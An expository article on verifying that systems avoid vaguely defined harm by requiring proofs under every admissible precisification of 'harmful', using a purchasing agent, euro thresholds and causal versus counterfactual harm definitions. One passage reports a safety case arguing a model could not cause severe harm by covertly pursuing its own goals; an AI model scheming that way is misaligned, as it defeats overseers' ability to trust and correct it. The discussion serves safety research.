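# Supervaluationist verification of vague harm properties

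## Vague harm definitions and what verification demands

Supervaluationist verification is a method for proving that a computer system avoids harm even though the word "harmful" has no exact boundary. It combines two older bodies of work. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, produces mathematical proofs that a system has a stated property. Supervaluationism, a theory in the philosophy of language, holds that a sentence containing vague words is true when it is true on every acceptable way of making those words exact. An engineer using the method collects the exact definitions of harm that are faithful to the ordinary word, then looks for a proof that the system does no harm under any of them.

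*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee relies on a world model (how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The paper's first example of a specification is that an AI system should never do anything that might plausibly cause harm to a human. It later concedes that "harm" is a vague predicate, because people disagree in edge cases about whether someone was harmed.

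### What a verifier takes and returns

A formal verifier needs a model of the system and a property written in a formal language. The model describes the states the system can occupy and the steps between them. The property is often written in temporal logic, which can express requirements about order, such as that a login must come before any access to data. A run is one possible course of the system's behaviour, from start to end, and a sharp property divides all runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it.

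The verifier searches for a violating run. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample that an engineer can replay step by step. If no such run exists, it returns a proof that covers all runs, including those nobody thought to test. Real tools sometimes return neither because they run out of time or memory, and Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can settle all questions of this kind for all programs.

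A purchasing agent is software that shops online with its user's payment card. "No single order exceeds 500 euros" is a sharp property of such an agent, since anyone with the list of orders can tell whether a run satisfies it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes formal verification for similar properties: that an agent operates only within approved systems, that access controls govern what a process can read or write, and that limits on data leaving a system hold.

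A precisely defined property can still be the wrong one to prove. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof helps only with verification. This distinction matters more as proofs take less work to produce. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (2026), whereas language-model agents now write proofs that an independent program checks. The same paper warns that a "verified" label can give false assurance when the theorem covers only one sequence of calls to a software library.

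The weak spot in verifying harm properties is the harm predicate, the word or formula in a specification that classifies outcomes as harmful or not. A verifier treats it like any other symbol, so whether the proof succeeds doesn't depend on whether the formula matches what people mean by "harm". Formal work can therefore take the predicate as given. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for instance, defines a harmless program as one that never enters certain "pre-defined" harmful states. This is all its theorem needs, but anyone applying the theorem still has to specify those states.

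### Borderline cases and the sorites

The purchasing agent can lose its user's money, for example by paying a fraudulent seller or ordering the wrong part from a shop that gives no refunds. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, counts direct or indirect monetary loss as financial harm, but its description of that category gives no amount. For an ordinary user, losing 1,000 euros is plainly harmful and losing ten cents plainly isn't. Some losses in between are borderline cases, to which "harmful" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases.

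Better measurement resolves some borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can settle some doubts by calculating his body mass index, and others by consulting a weight-for-height chart. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry would settle. A loss of 120 euros may well be such a case. The user can know the exact amount, her income and what she had planned to do with the money, and still be unable to settle whether the loss was harmful or merely annoying.

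Vague words lead to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". It applies to the purchasing agent as follows.

1. A loss of 1,000 euros is harmful.
2. If a loss is harmful, then a loss one cent smaller is harmful too.
3. Therefore a loss of one cent is harmful.

The conclusion follows after 99,999 applications of the second premise, and it is absurd. The first premise is hard to deny, so we have to reject the second. But in classical logic, denying the second premise means asserting that some loss is harmful while a loss one cent smaller is not. That sounds like a sharp boundary, which "harmful" seemed to lack. Anyone who writes a threshold into a specification asserts that such a boundary exists and also states the exact amount at which it falls.

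### Telling vagueness from ambiguity and ignorance

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, used invented predicates of whole numbers to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and from questions that may be unanswerable. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. Then "nice" is vague because its meaning is incomplete and doesn't settle whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. If "nice" instead has two complete rules, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous because it has too much meaning, and the rules give different results for 15. With the single rule "above 15", "nice" is neither vague nor ambiguous, though some questions about it may have no discoverable answer, such as whether there are infinitely many pairs of nice primes that differ by two.

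Ambiguity is easier to resolve than vagueness, because a speaker can say which sense she intends. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, recall a 19th-century New York case over a 75-dollar fee for inspecting three casks of whale oil as fish oil. The court used a colloquial sense of "fish" that includes all sea creatures, and the defendant used the zoological one. Both senses already existed, whereas a vague word has no such set of precise senses to choose from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who defines "harmful" as "costing the user 100 euros or more" is introducing a new word with the same spelling rather than discovering what the old one meant.

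"Harm" is also ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares two families of formal definition. On a causal account, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm to her. On a counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent seller whom the user was about to pay herself. This can be harm on the causal account but is not on the counterfactual one, and that difference would remain even if everyone accepted the same threshold in euros.

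Vagueness also differs from ignorance of the facts. If nobody knows whether the agent lost 40 euros or 400, a bank statement will help, and the uncertainty belongs in the model of the system. Philosophers called epistemicists hold that vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance. They think "harmful" has an exact threshold, fixed by how people use the word, but that nobody can know where it lies. Most philosophers find this hard to believe. This dispute may matter less for verification than for philosophy. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, set the epistemic view aside because models with many possible interpretations take a similar form to logics of knowledge, whichever side is right. An epistemicist could plausibly run the same check, treating the range of definitions as the candidates nobody can rule out.

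### What happens when one threshold is fixed

Suppose that a loss to the purchasing agent's users is harmful if it reaches a threshold *t*, and that any *t* from 50 to 200 euros is admissible, meaning that it fits the ordinary meaning of "harmful". (The figures are invented, and what makes a definition admissible is a separate question.) Suppose also that the worst loss in any run of the agent is 120 euros.

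With *t* = 100, the verifier returns a counterexample, the run that loses 120 euros. With *t* = 150, it returns a proof that no run is harmful. Both results are correct for the same agent. The certificate at 150 proves that no run loses 150 euros or more, but the label "verified harmless" makes it look like a proof about harm. It reaches that verdict only because of where the threshold was set, and nothing in the meaning of "harm" supports that choice. A developer who already knows that the worst loss is 120 euros can also get the certificate by choosing any threshold above that.

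Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not specify the exact threshold for "severe harm" and leaves society to decide the cases in the middle. DeepMind also published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers found no definition of severe harm in the safety case and decided they could not review the claim without one. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident with losses above 1 billion dollars, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. One of their sources was New York's RAISE Act, which by their account puts "catastrophic" harm at death or severe injury to more than 50 people,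 or property damage above 1 billion dollars. Neither threshold looks unreasonable, but an incident that kills 70 people and does little other damage is catastrophic under the Act and falls short of severe under the reviewers' definition.

### Truth under every way of making a word exact

Supervaluationism offers a way to reason with a vague word without picking one boundary for it. Van Fraassen (1966) first used the technique, in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, for names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems neither true nor false, since Pegasus does not exist. Van Fraassen considered every way of filling this gap with a classical valuation, which treats "and", "or" and "not" in the normal manner, whereas many logicians assumed that a language with such sentences needs an unusual logic. A supervaluation assigns "true" to exactly those sentences that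 all the classical valuations make true, and "false" to exactly those that all of them make false. The sentence about Pegasus gets no value, because one valuation makes it true and another makes it false. "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true, because every valuation makes it true.

Bennett and Gomez Alvarez credit Mehlberg with an early proposal to analyse vagueness through multiple precise senses, and Fine gave the idea its best-known formal treatment. In Fine's version, the gaps come from vague predicates, and a precisification fills them by giving all the vague terms sharp definitions at once, so that every case is settled. A vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible precisification, and false if it is false under every one. Precisifications must be admissible because some definitions get a word wrong, such as a definition of "harm" on which a loss of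 1,000 euros harms nobody. Van Fraassen needed no such restriction for names like "Pegasus", since the facts don't determine how many legs Pegasus has and one may assign it any number.

For the purchasing agent, "a loss of 20 euros is harmful" is false, since 20 lies below every admissible threshold. "A loss of 300 euros is harmful" is true, and "a loss of 120 euros is harmful" is neither true nor false. The second premise of the sorites is false because, under each threshold, exactly one harmful loss is a cent above a harmless one. That loss differs between thresholds, so no single loss is the boundary under all of them. Critics find it odd to assert that there is a smallest harmful loss while denying of each loss that it is definitely the smallest. Supervaluationists accept this oddity in order to keep the theorems of classical logic.

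### The verification condition

The condition for verifying a harm property follows by putting Fine's "every admissible precisification" in front of the verifier's "every run". Write *P* for the admissible set, *R* for the set of runs in the model, and *H*(*p*, *r*) for "run *r* is harmful under precisification *p*". The system is verified if and only if

∀*p* ∈ *P* ∀*r* ∈ *R* : ¬*H*(*p*, *r*)

The condition requires that, for every admissible precisification *p* and every run *r*, *r* is not harmful under *p*. The quantifier over *p* comes from the theory of vagueness, and the quantifier over *r* comes from formal verification. Combining them to test for harm is an inference from the two, and no established standard supports it. A failure consists of a run and an admissible precisification under which that run is harmful.

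For the purchasing agent, *p* is the threshold *t*, and *H*(*t*, *r*) holds when the loss in *r* is at least *t*. Counted in whole cents, there are 15,001 thresholds from 50 to 200 euros. To verify the agent, it is enough to check the lowest, because a run that loses less than 50 euros also stays below every other threshold. The agent is therefore verified exactly when no run loses 50 euros or more. If its worst loss is 120 euros, it fails at thresholds up to 120 euros but passes at every threshold above that, so it is neither verified nor refuted and its status is indeterminate.

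The condition requires each run to be determinately not harmful, that is, harmless under all admissible definitions. It is easy to confuse with a laxer test, which requires only that no run be determinately harmful. The agent with the 120-euro loss passes the laxer test, and so would an agent that lost 199 euros every time anyone used it, since that loss is harmless at *t* = 200.

No published study appears to have attempted to prove that a system meets the full condition for harm. Even the ordinary proof, which uses a single definition, is rare for current AI agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on large language models and concluded that no system gives formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees for these agents' plans. They identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent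 of language-model translations from plain English into a formal planning language were semantically correct.

Several works partly resemble supervaluationist verification. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system allows a set of safety specifications instead of one, because adequate specifications are hard to write, but it does not require the set to contain every admissible reading of "harm". They do suggest checking every member of a set where human behaviour is too complex to predict. There, the world model would list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check the specification against each. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on the probability that training produces a predictor whose deployment would carry more than a set level of risk of a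 harmful event, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky outputs. This bound would not show that each run is harmless under each definition of harm.

The closest match in technique is *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, a work on program analysis rather than harm (the heap is a region of computer memory). It defines a supervaluational semantics for checking programs whose memory the analyst can describe only in part. Its procedure uses a theorem prover to check a formula against all the concrete memory states that fit the description. The result is 1 if the formula holds in all of them, 0 if its negation does, and 1/2 otherwise. Verifying a harm property this way would require quantifying over the meanings of a word instead of the states of a machine.

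## Choosing the admissible definitions of harm

The verification condition takes the admissible set as given, so someone has to supply it first. Fine's theory treats admissibility as an undefined primitive, but his informal remarks yield two conditions. A precisification must keep the clear cases, and it must extend the meaning of the word without changing it.

### What a precisification has to keep

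Fine illustrates the clear cases with baldness. Yul Brynner is bald, Mick Jagger is not, and a man called Herbert is a borderline case. A precisification of "bald" may count Herbert as bald or not bald, but it must count Brynner as bald and Jagger as not bald. Soames's account of vague predicates in *The Possibility of Partial Definition* (2023) fits this constraint. The rules for a vague predicate give sufficient conditions for applying it and sufficient conditions for denying it, and they leave the cases in between open. A precisification can settle the open cases but may not contradict the rules.

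An admissible definition of harm must do more than get the clear cases right. Suppose a definition counts every loss of 300 euros or more as harmful, no loss of 20 euros or less as harmful, and a loss in between as harmful only if it happens on a Tuesday. It may get every clear case right, but it is absurd because the day of the week has nothing to do with harm. Fine compares a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it, and the Tuesday definition does not follow those notes. It can also make a loss of 60 euros harmful and a loss of 250 euros harmless, although a larger loss should count as harmful if a smaller one does. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* states the same kind of rule for "baby", which is that a precisification that makes a child of thirteen months a baby must make any younger child a baby too.

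According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge precisifications by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage they conserve, and striking the best balance sometimes means reclassifying a clear case. For example, a company might decide, for simplicity, that any loss counts as harm. That could be a good rule for its engineers, but a proof that used it would be about the company's rule, not about harm in the ordinary sense. Fine's stricter condition, that sharp definitions must preserve the clear cases, suits verification better because the certificate is supposed to be about harm as people already understand it.

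Both conditions assume that the meaning of "harmful" is incomplete and that a definition could complete it. *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following* (2005) points out that talk of admissible sharpenings depends on this view of meaning, which may go back to Frege. Most philosophers who treat vagueness as a matter of meaning accept this view. Someone who rejects it could still run the check, but would need another explanation of why these definitions belong in the set and others do not.

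### How little the clear cases settle

Suppose everyone agrees that losing 20 euros to the purchasing agent is harmless and that losing 300 is harmful. Counted in cents, there are 27,999 amounts in between. If each could be classed as harmful or harmless independently, there would be 2 to the power 27,999 definitions. The rule about order leaves only thresholds. Every threshold *t* above 20 euros and up to 300 fits, so there are 28,000 definitions. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a formalisation of Fine's theory in the proof-checking language Lean, also models precisifications of words like "tall" as thresholds.

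The range from 50 to 200 euros contains 15,001 possible thresholds for harm, counted in whole cents. The two agreed cases also allow 12,999 thresholds outside that range, so excluding them takes a further decision. More clear cases could justify the narrower range if, for example, a loss of 49.99 euros were clearly harmless and a loss of 200 euros clearly harmful, but people would probably start to disagree well before the cases got that close together. A survey could show where agreement ends, but someone would still have to decide how much disagreement makes a case borderline, and it would be unclear whether some cases count as "clear cases".

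The lower end of the range affects only whether an agent is verified, and the upper end affects only whether it is refuted. An agent whose worst loss is 40 euros fails at every threshold up to 40, so it isn't verified under the wide range, but it is verified if the lower end is raised to 50. An agent whose worst loss is 250 euros fails at every threshold up to 200, so it is refuted if the range ends there. It passes at 260, so extending the range to 300 changes the verdict to "indeterminate".

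### Two formulas for harm

So far, the threshold has applied to the amount of money lost. But an agent harms its user only if the loss is connected to the agent, and formal definitions of harm differ on what that connection must be. These differences are in the structure of the definition, so a range of threshold amounts doesn't capture them.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Write *a* for the action taken, *x* for the context, *y* for the outcome, *ā* for the default action and *U* for the user's utility, a number for how well off she is. *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The harm is then

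h(a, x, y) = E[ max{0, U(ā, x, Y(ā)) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y ]

This is the expected amount by which she would have been better off under the default action, given what actually happened. The maximum with zero means that cases where she would have been worse off count as zero. Computing this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes.

In their medical example, the formula assigns different expected harms to two treatments with the same survival rate. Half of all patients with a certain disease survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an allergic reaction, so 80 percent survive with either treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected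 harm of 0.1, the share of patients who are allergic and would have recovered untreated.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility *d*, the level of well-being a person can normally expect. Doing *x*, with outcome *o*, harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
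- **H2.** There are an alternative action *x′* and a better outcome *o′*, with u(o) < u(o′), such that doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*.

The accounts differ in how they define "caused." To test whether *x* caused *o*, one may hold some of the other variables fixed at their actual values, switch *x* to *x′*, and see whether the outcome changes to *o′*. Holding none of them fixed gives the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have occurred but for the action.

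In the example of the fraudulent seller, the agent pays 300 euros that the user was about to pay herself. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Let *A* = 1 if the agent pays, *B* = 1 if the user pays, and *L* = 1 if the money is gone. The user pays exactly when the agent doesn't, so *B* = 1 − *A*, and *L* = 1 if either pays. In the actual run, *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *L* = 1.

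With "do not pay" as the default action, the counterfactual formula sets *A* = 0. Then *B* becomes 1 and *L* stays at 1. The user loses 300 euros either way, so the harm is zero.

For the causal definition, let *d* be the utility of still having the money. H1 holds because she is worse off than that. H2 holds because if *B* stays at its actual value of 0 and *A* is set to 0, nobody pays and *L* becomes 0. The agent's payment therefore caused the loss and harmed her. The 300-euro loss is above every threshold in the range, so adjusting the threshold can't reconcile the two results.

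Richens and colleagues address pre-emption with a second version of their formula, which counts only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. Their example is a thief who steals a man's golf clubs moments before another thief would have. In our case, blocking the path from the agent's payment to the user's payment keeps *B* at 0, and the harm is 300 euros. Changing the default action can give the same result with no path blocked. If the default is "buy the part from an honest shop", the user has no reason to pay the fraudster, and the harm is again 300 euros. "Counterfactual harm" therefore becomes a precisification only after someone has fixed a default action and a set of paths, and Richens and colleagues leave both choices to the practitioner.

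Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the result. They also object that a default action can never be harmful on this account, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that the doctor's drug did harm the patient compared with no treatment.

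They also give a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire, but change the officer's choice to a rescue, the soldier lives. The causal definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. I think this is little more than a failure to help someone who couldn't be saved.

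Another of their cases can be adapted to shopping. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster 300 euros and the card issuer later refunds the whole sum. The user ends up with what she had at the start, so H1 fails and there is no harm on the causal definition. A counterfactual definition that holds the refund fixed gives a harm of 300 euros. The pre-empted payment is harm on the causal definition, but the same counterfactual definition gives zero for it if the user's own behaviour can vary. Neither definition is stricter in every case, so the verifier has to check both, whereas with thresholds it was enough to check the lowest.

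The debate has since moved on to a third structure, the cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments by the probability of counterfactual harm can produce one. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics rank at least as high as no treatment, and weak antibiotics rank at least as high as strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The comparison counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse they do.

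They prefer "interventionist" harm, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care. This avoids circular rankings once the utilities are fixed, but the ranking then depends heavily on which utilities are chosen. Two utility scales that both respect the agreed order of outcomes, from death to full cure, rank the three treatments in exactly opposite orders. Interventionist harm also doesn't fit the verification condition as it stands, because *H*(*p*, *r*) classifies single runs, whereas this definition compares averages over a population. The circularity is a problem for choosing among treatments, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual formula misclassifies any single outcome.

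### Sharpening the concept or replacing it

Whether these formulas belong in one admissible set depends on whether they make the same vague concept precise. The requirement to get clear cases right might exclude both if applied strictly. The basic counterfactual formula gets a clear case wrong if a thief clearly harms his victim even when another thief is waiting. The causal formula gets one wrong if the officer clearly didn't harm the soldier. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded from problems like these that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it.

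An engineer only needs a definition to be right about the runs in the model. A shopping agent's model contains no sharpshooters, but it may well contain pre-empted payments, so the causal definition can meet this weaker requirement more easily than the basic counterfactual one can.

The variation could also be called ambiguity. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from a man and thereby prevents a theft of two dollars, and a woman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal models are the same, but people tend to see harm in the theft and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and overall harm are different types of harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use one definition throughout and attribute much of the disagreement to the default utility, about which they think reasonable people can differ. For example, withholding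 a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he can't.

The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness makes little difference to the proof itself, but it affects who may narrow the set of admissible definitions. Fine gives ambiguous sentences almost the same truth conditions as vague ones, counting them as true if they are true on every disambiguation. Someone who writes a specification can say that she means direct harm, which removes the other reading. She can't remove the thresholds between 50 and 200 euros that way, because none of them is a sense the word already has. It is sensible to settle the ambiguity explicitly first and then quantify over the remaining vagueness. If nobody can say which sense was intended, both should stay in the set.

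### Who gets to decide

Users know best what a loss means to them, and some formal work already lets them choose how much harm to tolerate. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) lets a user set a bound on average counterfactual harm and then looks for settings that stay below it, but a fixed formula defines harm. An agent can also hurt people other than its users, and a person's own view of her interests isn't always the relevant one. Beckers and colleagues mention a child whose parent refuses her ice cream, where one might use the parent's utilities.

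Developers understand the system but have an obvious conflict of interest. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the conflict enters through the causal model. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. In the manufacturer's model, the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured him worse. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm requires that the alternative would have been no worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and believes he would then have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Both sides use the same definition of harm, so whoever lists the available actions decides the result.

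Regulators have the standing to settle publicly what counts as harm, but they have often left the word undefined. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI act, and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. Courts decide borderline cases one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Asgeirsson's view that a judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving, but that people who know what the legislature intended may be better at telling whether it *should count* as drunk driving. The same could hold for harm. Past rulings would supply clear cases, but a verifier needs its set of admissible definitions before the system runs, and a court usually rules after someone has complained.

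Removing a strict definition can only make a system easier to verify, and adding a lenient one can only make it harder to refute. Developers have a motive to do both, so they could propose any change, but people outside the company would have to approve each removal of a strict definition and each addition of a lenient one. I infer this arrangement from the logic of the verification condition, and I know of no regulator that uses it.

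### Errors in both directions

If the set is too small, the verifier certifies systems that are harmful under a reasonable definition. For example, if the set contains only thresholds from 100 to 200 euros, an agent that loses 80 euros of its user's money passes, although that loss is harmful at *t* = 50. Checking the proof does not reveal the missing definition, because the proof is correct.

If the set of admissible definitions is too large, almost no agent can pass. Adding a threshold of one cent rules out any agent that ever loses a cent. Structural definitions can have the same effect less visibly. For example, one could avoid choosing a default action by taking the greatest harm over all possible defaults, an option that Richens and colleagues mention and reject. On that definition, an agent that pays 220 euros for a printer has harmed its user by 60 euros if another shop sold it for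 160, so hardly any shopping agent would pass. Richens and colleagues raise a similar complaint against *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Its measure can assign harm to treatment 1 because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2, even though treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment.

Wrongly including a definition is easier to discover than wrongly omitting one. When a system fails, the verifier can report the run and the definition under which it is harmful, and people can debate whether that definition belongs in the set. A missing definition produces no such report. This is a reason to start with a generous set, perhaps including definitions generated by language models, and then prune it. The danger is that engineers will remove exactly the definitions their system fails. An objection should therefore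 identify a clear case that the definition gets wrong or a feature of it that is irrelevant to harm, and the people objecting should be relying on grounds they would have accepted before they saw the result.

### The argument that harm cannot be fully specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no choice of specification could ever be complete. His argument has three premises. There is a ground truth *O*, a function that classifies every state as harmful or not. A specification carries some information *I*. And *O* is external to the specification, so it contains information that *I* lacks. He concludes that

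I(O; I) < H(O)

Here *H*(*O*) is the entropy of *O*, the uncertainty about what is harmful, measured in bits. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. If the two were equal, the specification would fully determine *O*, and Young holds that this contradicts its being external.

The contradiction doesn't follow. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook, the coin is external to the notebook, yet reading the notebook removes the full bit of uncertainty about how the coin landed. Mutual information is less than the entropy of *O* exactly when some uncertainty about *O* remains once *I* is known. Young gets his strict inequality only by reading "external" as "not fully determined by the specification", which assumes the conclusion. He acknowledges that his assumptions about formal systems and external reference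 are open to challenge. The conclusion may still be true of harm, but it would need support from facts about harm, such as the ones that make it vague.

Young measures the ambiguity of a word by its "semantic entropy", the entropy of a probability distribution over its possible meanings, and conjectures that no system can certify its own avoidance of harm when this is above zero. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't defeat the use of a set of definitions in the way it defeats the use of a single one. If all 15,001 thresholds from 50 to 200 euros are equally likely, the semantic entropy of "harmful" is nearly 14 bits, yet an agent that never loses more than 30 euros is harmless under every threshold. This can be proved without reducing the uncertainty about which threshold is right. An epistemicist would say that the true threshold only has to be somewhere in the set. A supervaluationist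 would deny the first premise, since on that view no single function *O* classifies the borderline cases.

Two of Young's examples pose a harder problem than his theorem does. In one, a medical system instructed to minimize harm must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Treating the five minimizes total harm, while treating the one minimizes the worst harm to any individual. If both readings of "minimize harm" are admissible, each choice violates the instruction under one of them, so no policy for that situation can be verified.

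A robot can follow all its rules and still cause psychological harm if its specification left out that kind of harm. A set of definitions can fail in the same way, because each definition can refer only to what the model describes. Suppose the purchasing agent orders medication through a shared family account, which reveals the user's illness to her relatives. If the model records only payments and deliveries, no definition in the set can count this disclosure as a harm, and adding more thresholds in euros won't change that.

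## Constraints that link related terms

A specification for the purchasing agent would probably contain vague terms besides "harmful". For example, it might require the agent to refund harmful losses and to alert a human about seriously harmful ones. Each term has its own borderline cases, but their meanings depend on each other. If we define each term precisely on its own, we get some combinations of definitions that no English speaker would accept.

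### Connections among borderline cases

Fine describes a blob of colour that is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and red" is false because nothing can be both, even though "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. Any method that computes the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts alone, such as Strong Kleene evaluation, gives both compound sentences the same value. Fine explains the difference by considering the ways the words can be made precise, called precisifications. Some precisification makes the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red.

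Fine calls a logical relation that holds even among borderline cases a "penumbral connection". Internal connections relate borderline cases of one word. For example, if Herbert counts as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs. External connections relate different words, so if a blob counts as red, it can't also count as pink. Fine also suggests that if sociology is a science, then so is psychology. A penumbral constraint requires every admissible precisification to respect such a connection.

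"Harmful" has both internal and external connections. An internal one is that if a loss of 100 euros is harmful, so is a loss of 150 euros, other things equal. This is the ordering rule that reduced the possible definitions to thresholds. An external one links "harmful" to "seriously harmful", since anything seriously harmful is also harmful.

The phrase "other things equal" is needed because a larger loss may not harm a different party. Losing 100 euros may harm a student, while losing 150 leaves a large company unharmed. Bennett (2006), in *A Theory of Vague Adjectives Grounded in Relevant Observables*, puts a similar restriction in an axiom for words like "tall": if one thing is tall for its kind, then anything of the same kind that is at least as tall is also tall for that kind. Without the restriction, even a small giraffe would count as a tall giraffe because it is taller than a tall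 woman. Bennett also gives the axiom that whatever is very tall is tall, which has the same form as the rule about serious harm.

We can now define the admissible set. Let *K*⁺ be the runs that are clearly harmful, *K*⁻ the runs that are clearly harmless, and *C* the list of penumbral constraints. Then

P = { p : H(p, r) for all r ∈ K⁺, ¬H(p, r) for all r ∈ K⁻, and p ⊨ c for all c ∈ C }

where *p* ⊨ *c* means that constraint *c* is true under *p*. Other vague terms, such as "seriously harmful", add their own clear cases. The definition follows Fine's remark that the only condition for admission is to make the penumbral truths true, but applying it to a harm specification is an inference.

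### A loss that is seriously harmful but not harmful

Let *t* be the threshold for "harmful", from 50 to 200 euros as before, and let *s* be the threshold for "seriously harmful", from 150 to 400 euros. Suppose the agent's developer adopts the rule "refund every harmful loss", and a regulator requires a refund for every seriously harmful loss. Obeying the developer's rule should be enough to satisfy the regulator. To prove this, the verifier has to show that the following holds for every loss *x* and every admissible pair of thresholds:

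(x ≥ t → refunded) → (x ≥ s → refunded)

If *t* and *s* vary independently, the proof fails. The pair *t* = 200 and *s* = 150 is then allowed, and it makes a loss of 175 euros seriously harmful but not harmful. An agent that doesn't refund this loss obeys the developer's rule but violates the regulator's requirement, so the verifier returns the run as a counterexample. The counterexample is false because, by the meaning of the words, a seriously harmful loss is also harmful.

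The constraint that anything seriously harmful is also harmful becomes *t* ≤ *s*. It excludes the pair (200, 150), so the proof now works. If *x* ≥ *s*, then *x* ≥ *t*, so the developer's rule requires a refund. The proof doesn't use 50, 200 or any other specific figure, so it remains valid if people later revise the ranges.

There are 375,040,001 pairs of thresholds in whole cents, and the constraint removes 12,502,500 of them, about one in thirty. Removing even this small share can matter, because a proof must hold for every remaining pair and a single counterexample makes it fail.

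No adjustment to either range alone removes exactly the bad combinations of *t* and *s*. For example, starting the range for *s* at 200 would remove them by ending the overlap between the ranges, but it would also remove reasonable pairs, such as *t* = 100 with *s* = 150. Under the constraint, a loss of 175 euros can still be harmless, harmful but not seriously so, or seriously harmful. The constraint also allows *t* = *s*, which makes the two terms coincide. Anyone who thinks that "seriously" must exclude some harmful losses would write *t* < *s* instead.

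The constraint makes no difference to the simpler property that no run is harmful, because the lowest threshold, *t* = 50, is compatible with every value of *s*.

### One precisification for the whole run

A similar error can occur with one vague word if its definition changes during the check. Suppose the agent freezes the user's card as soon as the agent causes a harmful loss, and a separate accounting module refunds harmful losses at the end of the month. The property to prove is that every freeze leads to a refund. In one run, the agent loses 120 euros. If the checker uses a threshold of *t* = 100 when the payment is made and *t* = 150 at the end of the month, it finds a freeze without a refund. Under any single threshold, the user would get both a freeze and a refund, or neither.

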